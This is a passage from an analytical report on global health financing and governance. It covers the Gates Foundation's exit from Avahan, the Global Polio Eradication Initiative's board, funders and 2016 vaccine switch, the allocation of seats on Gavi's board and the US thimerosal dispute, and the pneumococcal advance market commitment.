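It is harder to say whether transferring Avahan late reduced its quality. Many of the losses happened because the foundation had paid for salaries and services that the government did not normally fund. If the government had helped design Avahan in 2003, it might have insisted on the cheaper version from the beginning, and sex workers would never have had the general clinics. Or it might have grown used to paying for them. The evidence that short notice does harm is much better, since groups with nine months to prepare had a far easier time than those with three or fewer. Gavi,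 which helps poorer countries buy vaccines, spreads the change over years by gradually raising the share that each government pays.

Even with preparation, a government may not pay on time. Avahan had reserves to cover the changeover, but the nine-month stoppage at Ashodaya began after the changeover was complete. A foundation that wants its work to last may need to keep emergency money available for several years after it leaves.

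## The Global Polio Eradication Initiative

The Gates Foundation could set a date for leaving Avahan because the government could carry on the work. The partners in the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), by contrast, have promised to finish their work by eradicating poliovirus worldwide.

Polio mainly affects children under five and can paralyse or kill them. According to Bristol, Hussain and Simoneau (2020), there were more than 350,000 cases in 1988, when the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, agreed to eradicate the disease. By 2000 there were fewer than 1,000 a year, but the last few have been far harder to prevent. *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* (Herriman, 2026) reports that the wild virus still caused 52 cases in 2025, 31 in Pakistan and 21 in Afghanistan.

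The Assembly's first deadline was 2000. Later plans called for independent experts to certify the world free of polio by 2005, then 2018, then 2023. In October 2023 the programme's board still aimed to stop the wild virus in 2024 and certify its eradication in 2026, according to GPEI's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2024). A year later the board extended the strategy to 2029, with a budget of $6.9 billion for 2022–2029. The latest target for wild polio is 2027, but certification requires a long period without the virus, so the cases in 2026 have almost certainly ruled out that date too.

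### The partners and their board

Six organisations run the programme. WHO provides technical direction and runs surveillance, which involves testing sewage and children with sudden limb weakness for the virus. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, buys the vaccine and works to persuade parents to accept it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) provides epidemiologists and laboratory expertise. Rotary, an international network of service clubs, took up polio in 1985, three years before the World Health Assembly did. It provides volunteers, raises money and lobbies governments. The Gates Foundation is the largest funder and pays for research on new vaccines. Gavi was the last to join. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Board Looks Into Means To Reach Polio Free World* reports that the head of WHO announced its invitation.

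Each partner has one vote on the Polio Oversight Board, which approves the strategy and budget. Other donor governments share a seat, and since October 2024 any donor that signs an agreement to give at least $100 million a year has had its own. Decisions need five votes, according to GPEI's *Polio Oversight Board (POB) Terms of Reference* (2024). Saudi Arabia had a seat by June 2025, although by the end of 2024 GPEI had recorded only $34.5 million from it, and nothing since 2016. It therefore holds its seat because of money it has promised. Afghanistan and Pakistan have no vote, although their health workers have to do the vaccinating.

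It is unclear whether the board answers to WHO's member states. GPEI describes the Assembly as its highest level of governance, and Aidan O'Leary, then WHO's polio director, called it the "final mechanism for accountability" in Devex's *Q&A*. Under the board's terms of reference, however, the board does not report to any other structure. In practice, the Assembly sets the goal and can question WHO's director-general, who holds one of the board's eight votes, but it cannot overrule the other seven on spending.

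### Who has paid

GPEI had received $21.8 billion by the end of 2024, according to GPEI's *Contributions to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, 1985-2024* (2025). The largest funders were:

| Funder | Contributions, $ million | Relative to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation | 6,179 | 28% |
| United States | 4,805 | 22% |
| Rotary | 2,764 | 13% |
| United Kingdom | 1,779 | 8% |
| India, for its own programme | 1,322 | 6% |
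| Germany | 894 | 4% |
| Canada | 834 | 4% |

These percentages overstate some shares. The American figure is the full sum that Congress approved, but since 2013 the total has included only what went through WHO and UNICEF. Rotary's figure includes $1.385 billion from the Gates Foundation, which GPEI also lists under the foundation's name. Without it, Rotary contributed about $1.4 billion, or 6 per cent.

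The overlap comes from a match that began in 2008. The Gates Foundation adds two dollars to every dollar Rotary raises, so $50 million from Rotary's members becomes $150 million for polio. GPEI has recorded roughly that amount from Rotary every year since 2018. The foundation would probably have spent much of this money on polio anyway, but the match gives Rotary's members a strong reason to keep raising money. They also lobby their governments to fund polio eradication.

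### Loans that the Gates Foundation repays

The foundation has also used loans to get more money from governments. GPEI's accounts show $66.7 million in 2011 and 2012 from loans by Japan's aid agency to Pakistan, for vaccine and its delivery. The Gates Foundation would repay Japan if Pakistan met agreed performance targets; otherwise, Pakistan would have to repay.

Leaving interest aside, the foundation would repay the $66.7 million loan if the campaign succeeded, and Pakistan would repay it if the campaign failed. A government that put its chance of success at 80 per cent would have an expected cost of 0.2 × $66.7 million, or about $13 million, for a vaccination campaign worth five times as much. Japan would get its money back in either case and could lend it again. The foundation would pay only for results, as in pull funding, but the vaccinators would have their money in advance.

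Pakistan met the vaccination targets, and so did Nigeria under a similar arrangement. But a country can meet such targets without stopping the virus, and Pakistan still has polio. GPEI also counts the Japanese loans among Pakistan's domestic contributions, which makes Pakistan look more self-reliant than it was.

Pakistan bore more of the cost of later loans. It has borrowed $527 million from the Islamic Development Bank since 2013 and must repay the principal, while the Gates Foundation pays the interest if Pakistan meets the conditions. In 2023 the European Investment Bank agreed to advance €500 million to GPEI for 2024–2026. The European Commission and the foundation will repay it, and how much each repays will depend on the programme's performance.

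### The 2016 vaccine switch

The programme's worst mistake involved the oral vaccine that had made most of its progress possible. The vaccine contains live, weakened poliovirus, which vaccinated children can pass on to others. This usually helps by immunising more people, but where many children are unvaccinated, the weakened virus can circulate long enough to regain the ability to cause paralysis. The injected vaccine avoids this risk because it contains killed virus, but it is less effective at stopping infected children from spreading polio.

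Poliovirus has three types. Wild type 2 had last appeared in 1999, but the type 2 part of the oral vaccine was still causing most vaccine-derived outbreaks. Because of this, 155 countries and territories switched over two weeks in April and May 2016 from the three-type oral vaccine to one that covered only types 1 and 3. They were meant to give children an injected dose to protect them against type 2, but manufacturers could not make enough, and dozens of countries had to wait for supplies.

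Some vaccine-derived type 2 virus was still circulating at the time of the switch. Each year there were more children who had never received the type 2 oral vaccine, so the virus could spread more easily. The programme's only fast-working tool against an outbreak was an oral vaccine against type 2 alone. This vaccine stopped the virus where vaccinators reached most children, but it could start another outbreak where they missed too many.

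In a draft report released in 2024, experts whom GPEI had asked to evaluate the switch called it an "unqualified failure" that had left more than 3,300 children paralysed. They put the cost of responding to the outbreaks at more than $1.8 billion. They said the switch failed because existing type 2 outbreaks had not been stopped beforehand, injected vaccine was in short supply, and responses to outbreaks were too slow and too small.

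The coalition was slow to correct the mistake. A more stable type 2 vaccine, much less likely to revert to a harmful form, came into use only in 2021, nearly five years after the switch. The full evaluation took another three years, though the partners deserve credit for commissioning and publishing such a harsh assessment of their own work. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because developing a vaccine takes years and bringing back the old one everywhere would have released more type 2 virus. But the evaluators' criticisms of the outbreak response were about decisions the programme could have changed much sooner.

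### The monitors' criticisms

GPEI has an independent monitoring board, chaired by Sir Liam Donaldson, a former chief medical officer for England. He told the oversight board in December 2025 that money kept flowing to countries regardless of performance, according to GPEI's *Meeting of the Polio Oversight Board (POB)* (2025). He also said that polio teams still worked separately from the staff who give children routine vaccines. The monitoring board's members wanted funding that rewarded improvement without punishing the most dangerous places.

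Jamal Ahmed, WHO's polio director, replied that the programme supported the principle, but that any such scheme had to suit very difficult local conditions. A finance committee would review how donors' money reached countries. His caution is reasonable, since cutting off a failing district would leave its children unprotected and allow the virus to spread elsewhere. The same risk means that a funder's usual sanction, the threat to withhold money, is not very credible in the places that matter most.

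Consultants found similar problems in how the partners govern themselves. Presern and Phillips (2025), in *Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) Governance Review*, warned of "group think" and reported that one agency had led the board for nine of the previous 13 years. Donor governments had less influence than other members, partly because their representative had to consult several capitals before meetings. Many interviewees thought the absence of affected countries was a serious problem. A 2020 review had reached much the same conclusions.

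The oversight board agreed to invite countries to its meetings more often and to merge its two monitoring bodies, but it kept a single rotating chair. In January 2026 Mike McGovern of Rotary succeeded Chris Elias of the Gates Foundation as chair.

### One goal and its costs

Organisations as different as a club network and the US government have worked together on polio eradication for more than 35 years. The best explanation is that they share one goal and can measure progress towards it. McGovern called eradication Rotary's "Moonshot" at a 2025 meeting recorded by GPEI. A laboratory can confirm whether a paralysed child has polio, and success means zero cases, so no partner can declare victory early or replace the goal with one that suits it better.

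But it was unclear whether GPEI's goal was to end only wild polio or all polio. In 2017 the board decided to dissolve GPEI once experts had certified the world free of polio. Vaccine-derived outbreaks were not yet widespread, so few people worried about the distinction. By December 2025, Rotary and WHO wanted to keep the partnership until every type of poliovirus was eradicated, while UNICEF and the Gates Foundation leaned towards changing it once vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus was gone. The donor governments had no common position, and the board put off the decision.

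Critics say the money already spent has made it too hard to stop. McGovern himself warned the board that extending deadlines without progress would damage its credibility. The $21.8 billion cannot be recovered, so the partners should compare only the cost of finishing with the consequences of giving up. The case for continuing is then strong, because the virus would spread again if vaccination stopped. WHO has long cited an estimate of up to 200,000 cases a year within a decade. But the estimate of what finishing will cost is weak. For 25 years the programme has seemed only a few years from success, which always makes another few years of funding look worthwhile.

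Polio also accounted for about $900 million of WHO's planned $4.4 billion budget for 2018–19, or a fifth, although the disease by then paralysed few people. Donors had earmarked most of this money, so WHO could not have moved it to something more pressing. The Gates Foundation gave WHO more than any government except the United States between 2014 and 2023, according to Devex's *Money matters*, and much of that was for polio. WHO came to rely on the polio programme for many of its staff in Africa, whose jobs would be at risk if polio were eradicated.

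Polio eradication also took resources from other health work. The UN Foundation's *Jointly Advancing Polio Eradication* (2025) concedes that programmes for a single disease can divert scarce resources, but argues that polio work also helps countries fight other threats. The UN Foundation has given GPEI $58 million, so it is not a neutral judge. Both claims have some truth. Polio workers have helped to detect and respond to other epidemics, but GPEI estimates that contributions in kind, including the time of local volunteers and health workers, are worth about as much as all the international money. Nobody knows what those health workers would otherwise have achieved. Counting these contributions, eradication has cost roughly twice what the donors have paid, and countries without a vote have borne much of the difference.

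### The American withdrawal and the 2026 outbreak

The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. The US government had approved $265 million for polio in 2024, with $180 million going through the CDC and $85 million through USAID. In early 2025 USAID ended its polio grants to WHO, and the CDC suspended its own, though UNICEF was still receiving American money that April. Donaldson called the withdrawal and the related cuts "the most significant disruption in GPEI history" in a letter reported in Dawn's *Global polio watchdog calls for ‘fresh thinking’ and ‘country ownership’ of eradication*.

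The United States stayed in GPEI, however. The CDC kept its seat on the oversight board, and in December 2025 the American government pledged $46.4 million. GPEI has no legal identity or bank account of its own, so a government can refuse to fund WHO and still support polio work through UNICEF. This flexibility kept the United States in the coalition, but it didn't replace the money for WHO's surveillance.

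The board approved a 2026 budget of $786 million, according to the minutes of its September 2025 meeting, compared with the $1.1 billion GPEI received in 2024. In December, donors meeting in Abu Dhabi pledged $1.87 billion, which reduced the shortfall to 2029 from about $1.7 billion to $439 million. GPEI's *Investing in Humanity* (2025) lists $1.2 billion from the Gates Foundation and $450 million from Rotary. The individual pledges add up to $300 million more than the stated total, probably because the foundation's match for Rotary is listed under both names. If so, the foundation made about 64 per cent of the pledges, more than twice its share of past funding.

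The number of cases has since risen. Afghanistan had recorded 42 by late October 2026, twice its total for 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Pakistan had 11 by the end of November, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026). Together they had about 60 by early December, according to Rahmati's *Afghanistan and Pakistan Record 60 Polio Cases in 2026* (2026).

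Afghan officials blamed the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. But *Polio* (Herriman, 2026) reports that the virus in three Pakistani cases near the border was genetically linked to Afghanistan, so it was probably moving in both directions. It is hard to say how much the budget cuts contributed. Vaccinators already had trouble reaching children in southern Afghanistan, and more money would not solve the problem Donaldson had warned about, that rival centres of power there made it unclear who was accountable.

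### Joint sessions with Gavi

The cuts pushed GPEI closer to Gavi. The two boards met together for the first time on 19 June 2025. The American representative asked who would pay for what, and several members called the meeting overdue. Polio teams and routine vaccination programmes often visit the same families separately, and a child who has never had a routine vaccine is likely to lack protection against polio.

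At the second session, on 2 December 2025, the boards agreed to concentrate on Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Nigeria and Pakistan, and to replace the single global plan with one for each country. Canada's representative said integration felt like "an old agenda", according to GPEI (2026). Germany's representative asked how much joint campaigns would save, and Ahmed estimated $0.30 to $0.40 per child. For the 45 million children in Pakistan's December 2026 campaign, that would be $13.5 million to $18 million, or about 2 per cent of GPEI's annual budget, which is useful but far too little to make up for the cuts.

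Gavi's more valuable contribution may be its support for the injected polio vaccine. During its own budget cuts, it protected funding for this vaccine and for a combined injection against six diseases, including polio. Both can protect children without risking a vaccine-derived outbreak. Gavi reports that the boards reviewed results from the four countries and set priorities for 2027 at a third joint session.

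## Gavi and the division of seats on its board

Gavi buys vaccines for children in poor countries. Unlike the polio programme, it gives the governments of the countries it helps votes on its board. They have five of the 27 votes, as many as donor governments have.

In the late 1990s few poor countries could afford the newer vaccines that children in rich countries routinely received, such as the hepatitis B vaccine. The Gates Foundation pledged $750 million over five years to change this, and in 2000 it launched Gavi with WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank. Gavi combines donors' money with the orders of many countries, so it can offer manufacturers large, predictable sales in return for low prices. It also runs the purchase subsidy for pneumococcal vaccines. Gavi now supports vaccines against 20 diseases, according to CIDRAP's *State Department agrees to reinstate vaccine funding for Gavi*. Gavi's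 *Annual progress report 2025* (2026) puts the results so far at 1.3 billion children immunised and 23 million lives saved. The number of lives saved is an estimate that depends on how many of the vaccines countries would have bought without help.

### The 27 votes

Under Gavi's statutes (2018), two-thirds of the voting members represent an institution or a constituency, and one-third are independent people whom the board appoints for their skills.

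| Member | Votes |
|---|---|
| Donor governments | 5 |
| Recipient governments | 5 |
| Gates Foundation | 1 |
| WHO | 1 |
| UNICEF | 1 |
| World Bank | 1 |
| Vaccine makers in industrialised countries | 1 |
| Vaccine makers in developing countries | 1 |
| Civil society | 1 |
| Research and technical health institutes | 1 |
| Independent members | 9 |

The chief executive attends without a vote. A board description from Gavi (2026) shows the same totals in May 2026.

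Board members must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present and voting. The quorum is 14, according to Gavi's *Board papers* (2020).

If all 27 members vote, it takes 18 votes to pass a decision and ten to block one. No row of the table has enough votes to do either. The donor governments, the Gates Foundation, WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank have nine votes between them, one too few to block a decision. The independents also have nine. Donor and recipient governments could block a decision together. The 18 representatives could pass a decision that every independent opposed, but only if all 18 voted for it.

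These thresholds fall when members stay away or abstain. If both vaccine makers withdraw because of a conflict of interest, 25 members remain and nine votes are enough to block a decision, so either of the nine-vote groups could do so. If only 14 members vote, five can block, so the donor governments or the recipient governments could stop a decision on their own.

Gavi's board can't delegate its largest decisions, including the long-term strategy and the list of countries that qualify for help, so a rich donor can't settle them in a small committee. The Global Fund, which pays for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, protects recipients differently, by dividing its voters into two blocs.

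### Constituencies and conflicts of interest

Gavi supports more than 50 countries, so each of the five recipient seats represents about ten or more governments. Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020) divide these countries into five fixed clusters. Donor governments group themselves around five "anchor donors", under rules they write. Each constituency picks its own representative, and the board's Governance Committee can object only if the candidate lacks the minimum qualifications or the constituency has broken its own selection rules. Each representative has one vote and can't split it, so the governments in a cluster have to settle their differences before the meeting or let their representative decide.

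Vaccine makers in developing countries choose their representative through a trade network. The network's rules (DCVMN, 2021) require the representative to be a chief executive or senior vice-president of a member company, and the seat rotates every three years. The person who represents all these manufacturers therefore also works for one of the firms that hope to sell to Gavi.

Gavi has good reason to include manufacturers on its board, because they know how much vaccine they can produce and how soon. It expects members to declare their interests and stay out of decisions in which they have a stake. Manufacturers also had a place on a smaller Executive Committee from 2008 until 2012, when they chose not to seek reappointment, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI "strengthens governance structure"* (2012). WHO and UNICEF also have a conflict of interest, because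 Gavi pays them for some of their work and both vote on its budget.

The most sensitive commercial questions go to the Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee, the only board committee that can make decisions itself. The minutes of a December 2025 meeting, published by Gavi (2025), list 14 members whose terms run from January 2026. They include Greg Widmyer of the Gates Foundation and the health ministers of Ethiopia and Burkina Faso, but nobody from a vaccine maker.

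### Influence without votes

The Gates Foundation has one of the 27 votes on Gavi's board, but it has often had a larger share of the seats in the smaller groups that prepare or make decisions. Under rules that Adams (2012) presented to the board in *Amendments to Statutes and By-Laws*, the Executive Committee reserved one of its eight ordinary seats for the foundation, while WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank shared two. The board abolished that committee in 2017. The foundation has one of the 14 seats on the market committee, still about twice its share of the full board.

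Gavi's permanent staff, the Secretariat, also have influence, because they write most of the papers. Members should normally receive these ten working days before a meeting, with the proposed decision already drafted. This doesn't always happen. Gavi's *Revision of Statutes and Introduction of Operating Procedures* (2020) shows that the Governance Committee considered the final text of the new statutes, which serve as Gavi's constitution, on 18 June 2020. The board met on 24 June, with the statutes on its consent agenda, which is for items that members expect to approve without debate. A minister who represented ten countries therefore had less than a week to consult them on the final text, although most of the changes were clarifications and the committee had been working on them since February.

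Donors without a board seat can influence spending through earmarked gifts. At Gavi's 2025 summit, the Spanish foundation "la Caixa" renewed a partnership in which money from the Gates Foundation raises its €9 million to €36 million (Gavi, 2025). In November 2026, the American charity evaluator GiveWell committed up to $214 million to malaria vaccines (Gavi, 2026). GiveWell's earmark probably adds to spending on these vaccines, because Gavi had warned earlier that year that fewer children would get them as a result of its budget gap.

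Recipient governments have fewer of these advantages. A board paper by Gavi (2017) described efforts to strengthen developing countries' participation, especially in committees, as "work in progress", 17 years after Gavi's launch. The same paper reported little appetite for giving committees more decision-making power, which at least kept decisions with the full board, where recipient and donor governments had equal numbers of seats. But a seat is worth less to a health minister with other duties than to a donor with staff who work on Gavi full time. Consulting several capitals before a meeting is also probably at least as hard for Gavi's recipient clusters as it is for donor governments on the polio board.

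### Why countries pay more as they grow richer

Recipient governments also pay for some of the vaccines. The poorest pay a small amount per dose. Once a country's average income passes a set level, its share rises each year until it pays the full price and Gavi's support ends.

Suppose a country's vaccines cost $10 million a year and its government pays 20 per cent. If its share rises by ten percentage points a year, the health ministry must add $1 million to its vaccine budget each year for eight years. If Gavi left all at once, the ministry would have to add $8 million in one year. The gradual rise also frees donors' money for poorer countries and gets finance ministries used to paying for vaccines before Gavi leaves.

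Average income is only a rough guide to what a government can afford. A country may count as richer because of oil or mining while its health ministry is still short of money. Children may then miss vaccines if the ministry doesn't pay its share.

Gillsater (2026), in *Resource Mobilisation Update*, expects recipient countries to spend $4 billion in 2026–2030 on their share of Gavi's programmes and on vaccination they fund alone. This is two and a half times the Gates Foundation's pledge for the same period.

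Researchers at the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, have proposed going further by having each country rank the vaccines it wants, pay for the most important ones itself, and use a single cash grant from Gavi for the rest. If a donor cut its funding, the country would lose the vaccines it valued least. Governments would also have more power to set priorities than their five board votes give them. But the poorest governments might not be able to pay even for their first choices, so the think tank envisages a gradual change.

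### The 2025 replenishment

Gavi raises most of its money every five years. For 2026–2030 it wanted $11.9 billion, and at a summit in Brussels on 25 June 2025 it announced it had secured more than $9 billion. The Gates Foundation, which co-hosted the summit with the European Union and Gavi, pledged $1.6 billion.

Only part of the $9 billion was new money. Center for Global Development's *Mind the Gap* found announced pledges of only about $7 billion. The total also included money left over from COVAX, the scheme that shared vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic, and earlier commitments to a facility that sells bonds against donors' future payments so that Gavi can spend the money sooner. Norway, for example, pledged 8 billion kroner but already owed 3 billion of that to the bond facility.

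The UK, the US, Norway and the Gates Foundation had provided 65 per cent of Gavi's funding since 2000. At the summit, the US pledged nothing, Britain cut its pledge by almost a quarter, and the Gates Foundation pledged about the same as last time, before adjusting for inflation. Several current and former recipients of Gavi's help made small pledges, including $1 million from the Central African Republic.

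By July 2026 Gavi had lowered its working budget to $10 billion and raised at least $9.1 billion of it. Donors had signed agreements for more than $4.9 billion, which Gillsater said was just over 63 per cent of all pledges. That implies total pledges of about $7.8 billion, so roughly $1.3 billion of the $9.1 billion must have come from other sources, such as money carried forward.

The board nevertheless kept its targets of reaching 500 million children and preventing 8 to 9 million deaths, according to Gavi (2026). It is hard to see how Gavi can meet these targets with 16 per cent less money than it had planned. Manufacturers have offered price cuts worth up to $200 million, which would cover only about a tenth of the $1.9 billion reduction.

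### The evidence on thimerosal

The American refusal to pledge came from Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, who said in June 2025 that the US would end its funding of about $300 million a year because Gavi ignored vaccine safety. He gave no evidence, according to KSL's *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*. He was particularly concerned about thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that he and anti-vaccine groups have linked to autism.

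Health workers in poor countries often use multi-dose vials because they are cheaper. Bacteria or fungi can get in each time a needle enters the vial, and the preservative thimerosal kills them. About 14 per cent of Gavi's vaccines contain thimerosal, according to *Gavi Welcomes Restoration of US Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026).

There is strong evidence that thimerosal is safe in these amounts. Thimerosal breaks down into ethylmercury, which leaves the body much faster than methylmercury, the more dangerous form of mercury found in some fish. WHO, the European Medicines Agency and the American Academy of Pediatrics have reviewed the studies and found no harm. Health Policy Watch's *US Freezes All Funds to Gavi Over Vaccine Preservative Thimerosal* notes that even the US Food and Drug Administration, which is part of Kennedy's department, has described a "long record of safe and effective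 use".

Manufacturers removed thimerosal from most childhood vaccines in the US and Europe about 25 years ago, as a precaution. American autism diagnoses kept rising afterwards, which would be hard to explain if thimerosal were an important cause. The US government also cites its vaccine advisory committee, which stopped recommending vaccines with mercury in June 2025, but Kennedy had replaced all the committee's members earlier that month.

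### What the US asked for and what it got

Congress approved $600 million for Gavi for the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, but the administration withheld it. Reuters' *Exclusive-US conditions funding to global vaccine group on dropping mercury-based preservative* (January 2026) reported that Gavi would have to phase out thimerosal to get the money. According to Medical Brief, Kennedy's department also complained that Gavi had refused to provide data and a detailed account of how it used American funds.

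The money would have expired on 30 September 2026. In May, a bipartisan group of senators wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose department formally controls the money, according to CIDRAP's *US lawmakers seek answers on blocked funding for Gavi*. Senator Jeanne Shaheen helped the health department and Gavi negotiate, according to her office's *After Months of Pressure from Senator Shaheen*. Rubio said in June that it was time to re-engage.

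On 29 July the State Department and the health department announced that they would release the full $600 million immediately. In their joint statement, published by HHS, Gavi undertook to "make every effort" to replace four kinds of vaccine containing mercury:

- meningitis A vaccines, with ones that cover more strains;
- five-in-one childhood vaccines, with six-in-one vaccines that also protect against polio;
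- pneumococcal vaccines, with ones that cover more strains;
- hepatitis B vaccines, with versions free of mercury.

Gavi also agreed to set up a dedicated team to monitor vaccine science, including safety. According to the statement, it had already stopped buying Covid-19 vaccines for routine programmes, cut staff in Geneva and reduced its funding for WHO. Gavi may not pass any of the American money to WHO. The US said it "expects to resume its place on the Gavi Board" and would base any future support on Gavi's progress.

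These terms are weaker than the original demand. The administration had wanted a plan to remove thimerosal from every vaccine Gavi supplied. The July list has no deadlines. It also omits a diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine and a tetanus and diphtheria booster, two of the six vaccines that Sassmannshausen identifies as containing thimerosal. The departments acknowledged that manufacturers would have to expand production, countries to adopt the new vaccines, and Gavi's board to approve the changes.

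Gavi had also begun some of this work for its own reasons. It started supporting the six-in-one vaccine and the broader meningitis vaccine in 2023, but a lack of money slowed their introduction. In a paper four weeks before the American announcement, Gavi asked its board to note a plan for faster adoption of the six-in-one vaccine. The plan would apply only if the vaccine cost about the same as the five-in-one and injected polio vaccines together, and if total spending did not rise. Children would benefit from the extra protection whatever the reason for the change. But Gavi might feel pressure to switch before the replacements are cheap and plentiful enough, which would leave some children without the vaccines they need.

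The ban on funding WHO changed little by itself. Gavi said other donors' money already covered its payments to WHO and that it would spend the American money on vaccines, as it had before. Gavi would have spent far more than $600 million on vaccines anyway, so the earmark redirected no money. The earlier cut to WHO's funding was a real change, although Gavi was also cutting costs because of its budget.

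Gavi said in June that malaria vaccines would probably be a priority for the money but that its board would decide, according to Rigby. The full sum would fill almost a third of the $1.9 billion gap. The July agreement contained no American pledge for later years. Gavi's managers can't give the US its seat back themselves, because donor governments decide among themselves who holds their five seats and the board then makes the appointment. In late November, Patnaik (2026) still described a "harsh climate on financing" and a rising anti-vaccine movement in *Gavi at Crossroads*.

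### What a board seat protects

A seat on Gavi's board gives its holder a say over money that Gavi has received, but no power to make anyone pay. Under the statutes, the board's decisions do not bind the organisations represented on it. Even a unanimous vote could not have released the $600 million, and the senators did more to release it than the board could, although they had no seat.

The US got its commitments while it was off the board. With a seat, it would have had one of 27 votes and would have needed at least nine allies to block a decision. Withholding the money allowed it to negotiate directly with Gavi. Recipient governments could have gathered ten votes to reject any change of vaccines, but they would have risked money that paid for their own children's vaccines.

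The board's powers still limited what the US could obtain. Gavi's negotiators could promise only to try, because the board made the final decision and its members could insist on affordable prices and adequate supplies. The size of the US share also helped Gavi. The US had provided 13 per cent of Gavi's funding since 2000, so the other donors could have replaced it by giving about 15 per cent more. They didn't, but Gavi kept operating for a year without the money. An organisation that relied on one donor for half its budget would have found it much harder to hold out for softer terms, however it divided its board seats.

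## The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines

Gavi's board can't make donors pay, but in 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation made a legally binding promise of $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies would receive the money only as they delivered doses. Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. WHO estimated in 2007 that it killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year.

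### Why manufacturers build too little

A vaccine factory is expensive to build but fairly cheap to run. Suppose a company spends $200 million on a factory that will make 300 million doses in its lifetime, and each dose costs another $1 to make. The company needs about $1.67 a dose to break even. But once the factory is built, a buyer acting for dozens of countries can offer $1.10. At that price the company loses most of its investment, but it would lose all of it by refusing. A company that expects this will build a smaller factory or none at all.

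Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) uses a model to show that it arises even when an altruistic donor bargains for a poor country after the supplier has invested. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster had proposed a remedy in 2004. Before companies invest, donors promise to top up the price of any vaccine that meets a set standard. In return, a company that takes the money must keep its own price close to the cost of production.

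*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains how the design of the subsidy affects a company's incentive to build capacity. If donors paid $3.50 on every dose until $1.5 billion ran out, a sole supplier making 30 million doses a year would collect the whole fund in about 14 years, and one making 60 million would collect it in about seven. Building the larger factory would bring the company the same total subsidy, only sooner. The paper's solution is to tie a company's share of the fund to the yearly quantity it promises to supply.

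### Invention or factory space

Kremer and Glennerster were thinking of diseases such as malaria, for which no vaccine existed. A commitment to buy a vaccine that doesn't yet exist has to reward years of research that may fail. The pneumococcal commitment mainly had to give companies a reason to make enough doses, because a vaccine against the strains common in rich countries was already available, and vaccines against the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials by 2007.

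Before a vaccine is invented, researchers know much more than donors about whether an idea will work, so it helps to make researchers risk their own money on it. When a vaccine is nearly finished, anyone can read the trial results, but only the company knows what production will cost, so donors may pay too much. Donors also have to decide how many suppliers they want. Reserving money for later entrants reduces the reward for the first inventor, which could be a serious mistake for a malaria vaccine. The sponsors of the pneumococcal scheme did reserve money for later entrants, because they wanted competition to lower prices and protect the supply.

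Kremer and colleagues think a more distant target might have brought larger benefits. But companies with a product close to sale have more reason to lobby, and a politician may have left office before a distant target produces results. Choosing a nearly finished vaccine made an early success more likely, but it also means we can learn little from the scheme about whether such a promise can lead to an invention.

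### The 2009 contract

Gavi's *How it works* gives these contributions:

| Donor | Commitment, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 635 | 42% |
| United Kingdom | 485 | 32% |
| Canada | 200 | 13% |
| Russia | 80 | 5% |
| Norway | 50 | 3% |
| Gates Foundation | 50 | 3% |

Each donor signed a grant agreement with the World Bank, which held the money and agreed to pay Gavi up to $1.5 billion as companies delivered vaccines. To stop paying, a new Italian government would have had to break a contract with the World Bank, which is much harder than letting a pledge lapse.

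The parties signed the terms in June 2009 and amended them in March 2011. Under Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011), a company had to promise at least 10 million doses a year for at least ten years, and could take up to five years to build the capacity. It received $7 a dose while its share of the subsidy lasted. After that it had to keep supplying at a lower "tail price", which Gavi's *Master Definitions Schedule* (2009) capped at $3.50. The cap could rise with inflation.

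Gavi and the recipient countries paid the tail price on every dose, including the subsidised ones. Ten years of supply at the target of 200 million doses a year would have cost them up to $7 billion, nearly five times the donors' special fund. Gavi's ordinary budget therefore had to cover most of the cost.

To qualify, a vaccine had to meet a target product profile, a list of minimum standards that WHO had developed:

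- It had to cover the strains behind at least 60 per cent of serious pneumococcal disease in the target region, including three named strains that were especially common in Gavi's countries.
- It had to produce an immune response that met WHO's criteria for comparison with a licensed vaccine.
- Babies had to need no more than three doses in their first year, and be able to have the first at six weeks.
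- It had to keep for at least two years in an ordinary vaccine refrigerator.

An Independent Assessment Committee of nine to eleven people decided whether a vaccine qualified, and nobody could appeal its decisions. The committee could relax the standards if no manufacturer could meet them in time, but it could never tighten them. This prevented another form of hold-up, in which donors demand a better product after a company has invested. The panel that appointed the committee included two manufacturers' associations as well as Gavi, the World Bank and WHO. This gave companies reason to trust the committee, but it also gave the industry some influence over who judged its products.

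UNICEF invited offers, signed the supply agreements and bought the vaccine. Gavi and the World Bank could jointly suspend payments if a vaccine lost its licence or its WHO approval, or if they decided that the scheme was irreversibly falling short of its objectives. This last condition gave the donors a limited way out of their commitment.

### What a promise of 30 million doses earned

In the first round in 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised to supply 30 million doses a year. That was 15 per cent of the 200 million target, so each company could earn 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. At a top-up of $3.50 a dose, that sum covers about 64 million doses.

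Over ten years each company would supply up to 300 million doses, so roughly one in five would carry the subsidy. Its total income for the full 300 million doses would be $1.275 billion (300 million × $3.50, plus $225 million), or $4.25 a dose. The companies received the extra money on their first doses, when they most needed to recover the cost of expanding. Both later promised more doses. GSK, for example, agreed in December 2011 to supply another 18 million a year from 2014, which earned it 9 per cent of the fund, according to Gavi.

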